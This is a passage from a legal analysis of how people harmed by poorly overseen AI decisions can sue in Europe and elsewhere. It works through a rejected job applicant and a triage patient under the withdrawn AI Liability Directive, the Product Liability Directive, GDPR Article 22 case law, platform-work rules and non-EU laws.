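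Distress is another possible loss. French courts can compensate it under the general rule on fault. In Germany, Section 253 of the Civil Code limits compensation for non-financial harm to the cases the law specifies, chiefly injuries to body, health, freedom or sexual self-determination. Anger at an automated rejection is not covered, although an illness caused by the rejection could be.

### Shifting the burden of proof

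National law sometimes relieves claimants of proving causation. Section 630h(4) of the German Civil Code presumes that a practitioner's lack of competence to carry out a treatment caused the patient's injury. If a hospital let an untrained nurse oversee triage software, which decides which patients doctors see first, and a patient's stroke was missed, the hospital might have to prove that a trained nurse would have missed it too. That would depend on whether a court regarded the oversight as part of the treatment. No comparable presumption covers recruiters.

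The Dutch reversal rule is broader. If someone breaches a rule meant to prevent a specific danger, and that danger then materialises, the court presumes that the breach caused the loss unless the defendant makes it plausible that the loss would have occurred anyway. The applicant could argue that the oversight duty exists to stop people from overlooking a system's mistakes, and that a recruiter overlooked one. The company would answer that a duty to provide "necessary" support is too general for the reversal rule, which courts apply most readily to concrete safety rules. The company probably has the stronger argument, unless it also ignored a precise instruction from the vendor.

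### The AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made it easier for claimants to obtain evidence and prove causation. Under Article 3 (reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*), a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system even before a lawsuit. The applicant would first have had to ask the company for the evidence, be refused, and present enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court could also have ordered the company to preserve its logs. If the company disobeyed an order during the lawsuit, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty in question.

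These powers would probably have helped her more than the proposal's better-known presumption of causation. Article 4 would have required courts to presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. The claimant first had to establish the fault, meaning a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage. The fault also had to be reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and the claimant had to prove that the output caused her damage.

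The presumption fits cases where a company gives its ranking software a badly chosen job description, because bad input is likely to affect the ranking. Poor oversight usually happens after the software has produced its ranking. Here, the software had ranked the applicant near the bottom before the recruiter opened the list, so better training for the recruiter would not have changed her score. She needs help proving that the careless review led to her rejection, and the presumption did not cover that link.

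The duties on the Commission's list support the same conclusion. For deployers, the 2022 proposal listed failures to follow the instructions, to monitor the system or suspend its use, and to use relevant input data. The 2024 update matched these to paragraphs 1, 4 and 5 of Article 26 but left out paragraph 2, which contains the oversight duty. Its preamble still allowed claimants to establish fault through other duties. The duty to suspend use might have helped the applicant most. If the company had kept using the software after earlier complaints about garbled CVs, she could have argued that it should have switched the software off, in which case there would have been no ranking.

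The Commission excluded cases in which a person only took an AI system's advice into account, because it thought causation was then no harder to prove than without AI. The worked example suggests otherwise, because the applicant must work out how a different person would have responded to the same ranking. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) described the directive as making it simpler to sue over discrimination by AI in recruitment. That description fits best where no human assessed the candidate. The applicant could have argued that confirming 400 rejections without opening the CVs was not an assessment.

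### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission announced the withdrawal in February 2025, and the notice appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October. According to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), the official reason was that the Commission foresaw no agreement. Soares's *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (2026) quotes Commissioner Jozef Síkela blaming "a big reluctance by the Council", which represents national governments.

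Parliament was divided too. Its internal market committee had considered the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. American pressure may have contributed, since US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a Paris summit around the time of the announcement. But Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal's prospects had looked poor before then.

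Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the AI Liability Directive would have led to fragmented national rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The Commission had originally argued the opposite, that national laws would diverge without a directive. Both arguments are plausible. The directive set only a minimum, so member states could have added their own rules, but without it they don't share even that minimum.

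The Commission promised to consider a new proposal or a different approach, but has not yet presented one. Parliament's legal affairs committee decided on 3 December 2025 not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

Parliament debated the subject again in October 2026, when Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who had led work on the AI Act's amendment, replied that the Act already provides a full rulebook. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, had told an interviewer that fines can punish a company without compensating anyone, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation. Benifei has the better argument on compensation for poor oversight, because no provision of the Act sets out how a court should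 resolve a case like the applicant's.

A new law might not help the applicant either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act covering the testing and development of AI, which is mainly the developers' work. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems* reports that a July 2025 study for the Parliament went further and recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, which means that a claimant does not have to prove fault. If strict liability applied to deployers and covered financial loss, she could leave the recruiter's training out of her case, but she would still have to prove causation.

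### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU did adopt new rules for defective products in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Member states must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and DLA Piper reports that Austria has yet to finish. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products.

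A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

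The rejected applicant gains little from the directive, which covers death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not enough by themselves. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. If the rejection had caused a diagnosed depression, she could in principle claim for treatment and for income lost through the illness, but not for the salary of the job she didn't get. She would also have to persuade a court that people expect ranking software to protect them from that kind of harm.

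The hospital patient is in a much better position. Suppose the triage software displays "low priority" in large green letters, hides the scan behind three clicks and gives no sign that its result is uncertain. A tired nurse confirms the result, and the stroke goes untreated. The vendor cannot rely on a warning in the manual, because under the preamble a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. A court must also consider foreseeable misuse, including what users do when their concentration lapses, and automation bias fits that description well.

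Once the patient has sued and presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, Article 9 requires the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The vendor may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can demand a version that a layperson can understand. The court must protect trade secrets, which it can do by restricting who sees them.

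Article 10 then makes proof easier in several ways. A court presumes a defect if:

- the vendor fails to disclose relevant evidence as required;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of the damage that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

Article 14 of the AI Act should count as such a safety requirement, because it requires human oversight to prevent or minimise risks to health. A patient who shows that nurses could not properly interpret or override the software's result would therefore not have to prove separately that the software was defective. The preamble gives missing logging functions as another example, which matters when a vendor would otherwise benefit from having recorded nothing.

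Causation also becomes easier to prove. A court presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, without explaining how the AI works. The vendor can rebut these presumptions, for instance by showing that the stroke was untreatable by the time of the scan.

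Because the rules start on different dates, triage software that first goes on sale in early 2027 will fall under the new directive but will be exempt from Article 14 unless its design later changes significantly. A patient could still argue that the screen was less safe than people would ordinarily expect, but she could not rely on a breach of Article 14 to trigger the presumption.

### Why poor staffing is not a product defect

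If the screen is well designed but the hospital puts an untrained nurse in charge of it, the product has no defect. The nurse's training is part of how the hospital runs its service, and the directive does not apply to services as such. The businesses that can be liable under it include manufacturers, importers and, in some cases, distributors, but not organisations that merely use a product.

A deployer can become a manufacturer if it develops software for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's software and puts it into service. A hospital that built its own triage tool could therefore be liable for a confusing screen, but a claim about an untrained nurse would still need another legal basis. The directive does not affect national claims for negligence and breach of contract, so the patient can sue the hospital separately. However, she could not use Article 9 to obtain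 the hospital's staff training records in that lawsuit, and the directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties in her claim against the vendor. The withdrawn proposal would have covered both situations.

Bad design and bad staffing may also occur together. Article 13 does not reduce the vendor's liability to the patient because someone else contributed to the damage, so she could recover her whole loss from the vendor even if a trained nurse would have noticed the stroke. The vendor could then seek a contribution from the hospital where national law allows it, and the nurse's lack of training would become an issue between them.

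## Which existing European rights can be used against poor oversight?

The rejected applicant can already use the GDPR without having to prove that Article 26 of the AI Act protects her personally. Her claim is strong if the recruiter's role was a formality, but weaker if the recruiter looked at her CV but was untrained or rushed. A 2024 directive gives workers on digital platforms specific rights to human oversight and review. Someone turned down by a public body can ask a court to annul the decision, and a victim of discrimination can sue without mentioning oversight.

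### When a decision is solely automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the preamble is "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". The right applies even if the software does not profile anyone, and *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) gives the example of speeding fines based purely on evidence from speed cameras.

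The rule has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The right to human intervention therefore applies to automated decisions that the GDPR allows. If no exception applies, the company should not have rejected the applicant automatically. In practice, she would ask for much the same thing in both situations, namely that somebody read her CV.

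The company would probably rely on the contract exception. The EU's data protection authorities accept in their 2018 guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. That argument is much harder to make for 400 applications, which a recruiter handling 30 an hour could finish in two working days.

### When a score is already a decision

The leading case on Article 22 began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, sent it a negative assessment of her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase some data she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner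 in Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and OQ went to court.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would not apply to the agency, and the customer could not get an explanation from the bank either, because banks generally do not know how the agency calculated the score.

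The judges also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judges relied on the German court's description of the banks as depending heavily on the score. In another case, the parties might spend most of the trial arguing over the extent of such reliance.

The applicant would argue that the ranking was the real decision because the recruiter confirmed all 400 rejections unchanged. The company would answer that *SCHUFA* involved three parties, and that the Court wanted to close a gap between the agency and the bank. Here one company runs the software and rejects the candidates, so it is responsible for the whole process, leaving no gap. That distinction is fair, but it would oddly subject an employer that bought its scores from an agency to a stricter rule than one that ran the same software itself.

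### When a human check does not count

Even without *SCHUFA*, the applicant can argue that the recruiter's confirmation was too superficial to count as human involvement. The best-known European rulings on this come from Amsterdam, where drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said that software flagged suspicious activity and that employees then investigated each case under internal protocols, which required them to consider facts beyond the software's output. In 2021, the district court accepted that the decisions were not fully automated and rejected the drivers' request for information about the algorithm (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

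On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. Uber could not explain how its employees had influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, Uber had not shown that its Kraków risk team's involvement was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

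These rulings help the applicant because Uber had what many companies would present as proof of good oversight, including a specialised team and written instructions, but lacked evidence that anyone had used their judgement on these drivers. A company whose logs show 400 confirmations 36 seconds apart has the same problem. However, the fourth driver's case suggests that the threshold is low, since one interview was enough and the summaries do not suggest that the court examined how well the interviewer understood the fraud software.

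The drivers also requested information, which in the Ola case included a fraud probability score, an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides, according to WageIndicator. The court largely granted such requests. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the companies had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight, and could not withhold everything as a trade secret.

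Uber then failed to provide the required information to two of the drivers. A court ordered it to pay them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. The threat of such penalties makes a court order more useful to a claimant than a letter from a regulator.

Public enforcement of Article 22 took longer. In 2020, the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority has now fined Uber €824,990,000. Uber had automatically suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed others because of low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence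 of human intervention". Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

The size of the fine shows that regulators take Article 22 seriously. But the case took six years, and it has little bearing on poor oversight because nobody was overseeing these decisions.

### Where the GDPR and the AI Act diverge

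Article 22 depends on whether a human really made the decision, while the oversight duty depends on how the deployer chose and equipped its overseers. A company can therefore breach one rule and comply with the other, as the following versions of the hiring example show.

| How the company handles the 400 applications | Is the decision solely automated under Article 22? | Does the company breach the oversight duty? |
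|---|---|---|
| The software sends the rejections and nobody is in charge of it | Yes | Yes |
| An untrained recruiter who may not overrule the software confirms the list unread | Very probably | Yes |
| A trained recruiter who may overrule the software confirms the list unread | Probably | Uncertain |
| An untrained recruiter opens every CV and overrules some rankings | Probably not | Yes |
| A trained recruiter with enough time reads every CV and misses one mistake | No | No |

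The GDPR leaves a gap when an untrained recruiter opens every CV. The recruiter makes real decisions, but they may be bad ones because he or she does not know that the software garbles two-column layouts. A rejected applicant cannot easily claim that the decision was solely automated, although the company has plainly breached Article 26(2) of the AI Act.

Article 22 of the GDPR can also reach further than the AI Act, as when the trained recruiter confirms the list without reading it. The recruiter's training and authority may satisfy Article 26(2) of the AI Act, but they don't take the decision outside Article 22 if the recruiter never used them.

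The 2018 guidelines could narrow the gap because they require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. On a strict reading, an untrained recruiter lacks that competence, so even reviewing every CV might not count as human involvement. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and a judge may hesitate to call a decision "solely" automated when a person spent two minutes on it and sometimes disagreed with the software. The applicant would need to show that the recruiter's ignorance made the review worthless, for example because the recruiter had only ever seen the software's summary.

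The GDPR also has two practical advantages. It already applies, while the oversight duty does not start until December 2027. It has no exemption for software that was on the market before a certain date, so people affected by older systems can rely on it indefinitely.

### Finding out what went wrong

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had indicated that she could not afford it. An Austrian court ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The information it gave CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, which did not explain the refusal.

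The Court of Justice held that people subject to a solely automated decision have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough. The organisation might instead explain how different data would have changed the result. If it claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must submit that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

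The applicant would learn from a proper explanation that the software found no relevant experience and that ten years of such experience would have moved her up the list. The Court linked the right to an explanation to the right to contest the decision, because people cannot sensibly challenge reasons they do not know.

But the applicant may not be entitled to this explanation if the recruiter was genuinely involved, because the Amsterdam court limited the right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises that limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes. He also points out that the Austrian data protection authority granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. Article 86 of the AI Act will cover many of these cases once the high-risk rules apply.

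Until then, she can use the ordinary right of access, which applies whether or not the decision was automated. It entitles her to a copy of the personal data the company holds about her, normally within a month. If the company has stored "years of experience: 0" next to her name, that entry is personal data, and she can demand that the company correct it. An access request may be the simplest way for her to discover the mistake.

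If the company refuses, she can complain to the data protection authority. The GDPR is far more useful here than the AI Act's complaint procedure, because she can challenge a binding decision on her complaint in court. The Court of Justice required full judicial review of such decisions, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that judges should check only whether the authority had handled the complaint properly.

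### Damages and court orders under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR gives a right to compensation to anyone who suffers material or non-material damage because of a breach of the regulation. The applicant can therefore claim lost wages without having to address the German debate about protective statutes or the Irish restrictions on purely financial loss. She has to prove the breach, her damage and the causal link. The law presumes that the company was at fault unless it proves that it was not responsible in any way.

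In *juris* (2024), the Court of Justice held that an organisation cannot avoid liability simply because someone acting under its authority ignored instructions. If the company had told its recruiter to read every CV, it would also have to show that it made sure the recruiter did so.

She still has to prove causation. If the breach is an automated decision, she has to show what a genuine human review would have changed, which again depends on how likely the reviewer was to catch the mistake. She may do better with Article 5, which requires personal data to be accurate, because the software recorded her ten years of experience as none. If this inaccuracy is the breach, she only has to show what would have happened if the software had read her CV correctly.

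Suppose it would then have placed her among the five interviewees, each with an equal chance of the job. Her chance would have been 20%, compared with 12.5% if she has to rely on a better recruiter who catches 70% of such mistakes. With €15,000 in lost wages, those chances are worth €3,000 and €1,875. This helps her only where courts compensate lost chances.

The company would reply that Article 5 requires only "every reasonable step" to correct inaccurate data, and that it had bought reputable software. The applicant could then point to poor oversight, since giving a competent person time to compare the software's output with the CVs is surely a reasonable step. Article 26(2) of the AI Act will make this harder to dispute.

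She could also claim compensation for the distress the rejection caused. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a breach alone does not justify compensation, but that damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank employee had sent a message about a job applicant's salary expectations to the wrong person. The Court accepted that negative feelings such as annoyance can count as damage if the person proves that they felt them and that the breach caused them.

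Compensation for distress alone is likely to be small. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for Facebook users who had merely lost control over their data in a leak. An unfair rejection may be more serious, but the compensation will rarely cover the cost of a lawyer.

*Quirin Privatbank* also limits the court orders she can get. Article 79 guarantees an effective judicial remedy to people whose GDPR rights an organisation has infringed. A court can therefore order the company to give her access to her data, correct them, or provide human intervention where Article 22 requires it. But the judges held that the GDPR does not itself entitle people to an order preventing future breaches if they are not asking for the erasure of their data. Member states may provide for such orders, so whether she can stop the company from rejecting her automatically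 next time depends on national law.

The GDPR allows non-profit organisations to act for people who authorise them, and this is not limited to consumers, unlike the collective actions that the AI Act permits. Some countries go further. In the Netherlands, the foundation WIE International has brought a collective action against Uber for drivers in seven countries. In its summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 of the GDPR by letting software set drivers' pay and allocate rides. It wants a court to stop this and award damages.

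In a preliminary estimate for the foundation, the consultancy Oxera calculated that the system lowered hourly earnings for 48% of drivers in its Dutch data, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These are a claimant's figures, which Uber can dispute, and no court has ruled on them. But they show why Article 22 may be more useful to workers whom software affects every day than to an applicant it affected once. Workers can also compare their earnings before and after a change in the system, which gives them better evidence of their losses.

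### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision. A company that screened 400 CVs automatically would no longer have to explain why its recruiters could not read them. It would still have to offer human intervention on request, but most rejected applicants never request it.

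Member states seem to have had doubts about this. In March 2026, the digital rights network EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a compromise text under discussion in the Council appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. The Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. It will next negotiate with the Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The current Article 22 applies until the two institutions agree on a new version.

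### What platform workers can demand

Drivers and couriers who work through an app have stronger rights under the Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024. Its rules on automated systems protect the self-employed as well as employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn it into national law.

Suppose a delivery platform suspends a courier because its software mistakes a dead phone battery for an attempt to fake her location. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate her account. Article 11 entitles her to an explanation and a written statement of reasons. She can also ask the platform to review the decision, and it must send her a substantiated reply within two weeks.

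If the decision infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is no longer possible, offer adequate compensation. Article 18 requires member states to ensure that workers can obtain redress, including compensation, when a platform infringes their rights under the directive.

The provision on overseers closely resembles Article 26(2) of the AI Act, which makes the differences easy to see.

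| | AI Act, Article 26 | Platform Work Directive, Articles 10, 11 and 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers | Necessary competence, training, authority and support | Necessary competence, training and authority, including to override decisions |
| Staffing | No separate rule | Sufficient human resources for effective oversight |
| Overseers who disagree with the system | No specific protection | Protection against dismissal and other penalties for doing their job |
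| Individual decisions | A human need not take them, except for some biometric matches | A human must take the most serious ones |
| Review | No individual right | Reply within two weeks |
| Compensation | No provision | Express right to redress |

The protection against dismissal addresses a problem that training cannot solve. An overseer may know that the software is wrong and still confirm its result because overruling it too often would annoy a manager. The directive explicitly prohibits companies from punishing overseers for using their authority, while the AI Act only requires that overseers have "authority", which arguably implies the same prohibition.

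The comparison does not help the rejected applicant, though. Parliament and the Council adopted the two laws within months of each other, so a company could argue that they knew how to give individuals a right to human review and compensation and chose to do so only for platform workers. The applicant can answer that the difference in detail proves little, because the directive deals with a particular working relationship while the AI Act covers areas as different as border control and credit. The company probably has the stronger argument, at least on damages.

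Even platform workers may not be able to enforce the general oversight duty. Article 18 covers infringements of workers' "rights arising from this Directive". The courier clearly has a right to a review, but it is less obvious that a platform infringes her rights merely by having too few trained overseers. A court may therefore face the same question as under Article 26(2). The answer should matter less in practice, because she can challenge the suspension itself.

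The directive also depends on national legislation. A courier in a country that missed the deadline for implementing it cannot rely on it directly against a private platform. She can still use Article 22 of the GDPR, as the Uber drivers did, and she may have a claim against the state for the delay.

### Annulling decisions by public bodies

Someone wrongly refused housing benefit often gains more from having the refusal annulled than from damages. Administrative courts could annul such refusals long before the AI Act, because public bodies generally have to investigate the facts and give reasons for their decisions.

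Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, applied these principles to algorithms in judgment no. 2270 of April 2019. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to schools across the country. Some received posts far from home and at a school level they had not preferred, and nobody could explain why. The court accepted that software can be useful for such large, repetitive tasks. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule, which the teachers had to be able to understand and the court had to be able to review. Neither could, so the court annulled the assignments.

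In December, the court ruled on a related dispute over teachers' transfers and, in judgment no. 8472, set out three requirements for algorithmic decisions by public bodies. People must be able to learn that an algorithm is involved and how it works, the algorithm must not discriminate, and it must not be the only basis for the decision. For the last requirement, the court drew on Article 22 of the GDPR and required a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or refuting the automated result. As in the earlier case, the teachers won the removal of an unlawful decision but no payment.

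A benefit claimant could make a similar argument if a caseworker had confirmed a false risk score without looking at the file. It could be enough that the office cannot give an understandable reason for the refusal, or that nobody there assessed her case. She would not have to prove that the caseworker lacked training or that a better one would have noticed the mistake, which avoids most of the evidence problems that make damages claims difficult.

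Annulment has its own limits. The deadlines are short, typically one month for an objection in Germany and 60 days for an action before the Italian administrative courts. German courts also do not annul a decision merely because of a procedural error that obviously did not affect the outcome. For example, they would not annul a refusal because the caseworker was untrained if the claimant's income was too high for the benefit anyway. Even after an annulment, the office may refuse the benefit again with better reasons.

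A claimant who has lost money in the meantime, for instance because her landlord evicted her, has to bring a separate claim for compensation. The annulment helps by establishing that the refusal was unlawful, but she still has to meet the other conditions for state liability.

### Discrimination without an oversight claim

EU directives prohibit employers from discriminating on grounds of sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. The rules cover recruitment and include indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. They apply whether a recruiter or software caused the disadvantage. The claimant does not have to show that anyone breached an oversight duty, and an employer cannot defend itself by proving that it complied with one.

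An Italian case against Deliveroo shows how such a claim works. The company ranked its riders by reliability, and those with better rankings could book shifts earlier. Riders who missed a shift without cancelling in time lost points, whether they had been on strike, ill or careless. In December 2020, a court in Bologna found that the ranking system indirectly discriminated against riders who took part in strikes, and ordered the company to pay €50,000 to the trade unions that had sued. This was arguably also an oversight failure, because nobody checked why a rider was absent, but the unions did not need to prove such a failure.

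A preference for two-column CVs is not a protected characteristic, but the rejected applicant's case would change if the layout were connected to one. Suppose she is blind and uses a program that produces CVs in a format the ranking software cannot read. The software would then put blind applicants at a disadvantage, and she could sue for disability discrimination. The employer may be able to justify some criteria that disadvantage a group, such as requiring a driving licence for a delivery job, but it is hard to think of a legitimate reason for misreading a CV.

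Discrimination law also makes proof easier. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. The claimant may still struggle to find those facts. Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer in Germany, applied twice for the same position and was rejected both times without an interview. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that EU law did not entitle her to learn whom the employer had hired or why. But it added that if an employer refuses to disclose any information, a national court may count that refusal against the employer.

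Statistics can supply the missing facts, particularly for biases that can't be seen in a single CV. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals often overruled a biased model, yet their decisions still disadvantaged women. A company in that position might have met its oversight duty but would still be liable if women could show the pattern. That is difficult because each applicant knows only her own result, while the company holds the figures for all 400 applicants.

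For a job applicant, discrimination law differs most from the other routes in the compensation it offers. EU law does not allow states to make this compensation depend on the employer's fault. Germany lets rejected applicants claim compensation for the discrimination itself, even if they would not have got the job in a fair selection, though they can then receive at most three months' salary, or €9,000 for a job that pays €3,000 a month. The blind applicant could therefore receive several times the value of her lost chance without having to prove what a better recruiter would have done. But she normally has to claim in writing within two months of the rejection, and the company can take one of those months to answer her request for her data.

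## How do countries outside the European Union answer the question?

Legislatures outside the EU have taken three approaches to private enforcement. The United Kingdom and Quebec let people sue when an organisation denies them a human review, and Brazil's AI bill would do the same. Colorado and California leave enforcement to public authorities. South Korea's AI law does not mention private suits, an omission that in an American federal statute would now almost always mean that nobody can sue. None of these laws expressly lets a rejected job applicant claim damages because the recruiter had no training in overseeing the AI system.

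| Law | Status | Oversight or review it requires | Private suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | New rules in force since February 2026 | Human intervention on request, if a significant decision had "no meaningful human involvement" | Allowed |
| Quebec, private-sector privacy law | Rule in force since September 2023 | A chance to submit observations to an employee "in a position to review the decision" | Allowed |
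| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate in December 2024 | Human supervision of high-risk systems, and a right to human review | Allowed |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Applies from 1 January 2027 | An opportunity for "meaningful human review" after an adverse outcome | Barred |
| California, privacy regulations | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 | No general duty, but notice and opt-out rules apply where no competent human decides | Barred |
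| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | Human management and supervision of high-impact AI | Not mentioned |

### Laws that let people sue

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute and so no counterpart to Article 26(2). It regulates automated decisions through data protection law, which it inherited from the EU and partly rewrote in 2025. The law used to restrict solely automated decisions with significant effects. It now permits most of them, with tighter limits for those that use sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the people affected and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

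These safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can add detail by regulation. The applicant whose recruiter confirmed 400 rejections unread has a good argument that this was not meaningful involvement. If the company then refused her a human review, she could ask a court to order one, or claim compensation, including for distress. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), a case about pension statements posted to old addresses, the Court of Appeal held that compensation claims need not reach a minimum level of seriousness.

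However, British law has the same gap as the GDPR, because an untrained recruiter who opens every CV probably counts as meaningfully involved.

Quebec's rule has a narrower scope because it covers only decisions based exclusively on automated processing. The company must tell the applicant that the decision was automated no later than when it rejects her. If she asks, it must disclose the personal information it used and the main factors behind the result. She can then put her case to an employee who is able to review the decision. That wording arguably requires some competence as well as authority, but the employee doesn't have to decide in her favour or even give her a reasoned reply.

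Quebec's privacy law is more generous on damages. If a company infringes a right under that law intentionally or through gross fault, and the infringement causes an injury, the court must award at least C$1,000 in punitive damages. For 400 applicants, the minimum would total C$400,000, although each would have to show an injury.

Ordinary compensation in Quebec depends on the Civil Code's general rule on fault. That rule resembles the French one, but the Supreme Court of Canada held in *St. Lawrence Cement v. Barrette* (2008) that breaching a statutory standard is not automatically a civil fault. The claimant must also show that a reasonable person would have acted differently, which may not be hard when reviewers have 36 seconds per CV.

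Brazil already lets people request a review of solely automated decisions, but not necessarily by a human. Congress tried to require a human reviewer in 2019, but the president vetoed the clause. Brazil's AI bill would give people affected by high-risk systems a right to human review, taking account of the context, the risk and the state of the technology. It would also separately require human supervision, which makes it the closest of these laws to the AI Act.

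Under the Senate's text, people could go to court, individually or collectively, to defend their rights and interests under the law. Courts would apply existing consumer and civil law to claims for damages, and would reverse the burden of proof if the victim was in a weak position or the system's workings made proof excessively difficult. That could help an applicant who cannot obtain the recruiter's training file. A court would still have to decide whether "rights and interests" include an interest in competent supervision, but the text would give the applicant a much stronger basis for a claim than Article 26(2) does.

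### Colorado replaces its AI Act

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in the United States. It required deployers to let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review if technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, which stated that it provided no basis for private suits under any other law.

Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and the state attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement temporarily, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the federal attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI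 Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's new AI law drops the earlier act's duty of reasonable care and annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It applies to technology that "materially influences" an important decision, including those on employment, lending, housing and essential public services. After an adverse outcome, the deployer must explain the technology's role and offer an opportunity for meaningful human review (DLA Piper, 2026).

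Lowenstein Sandler reports that Colorado's law also requires deployers to tell people how to request their personal data and correct errors in it. If the applicant lived there, she could have the software's mistake corrected and ask a person to reconsider. But the company would owe her that review only if it were commercially reasonable, and an employer that had already filled the post would probably argue that it was not.

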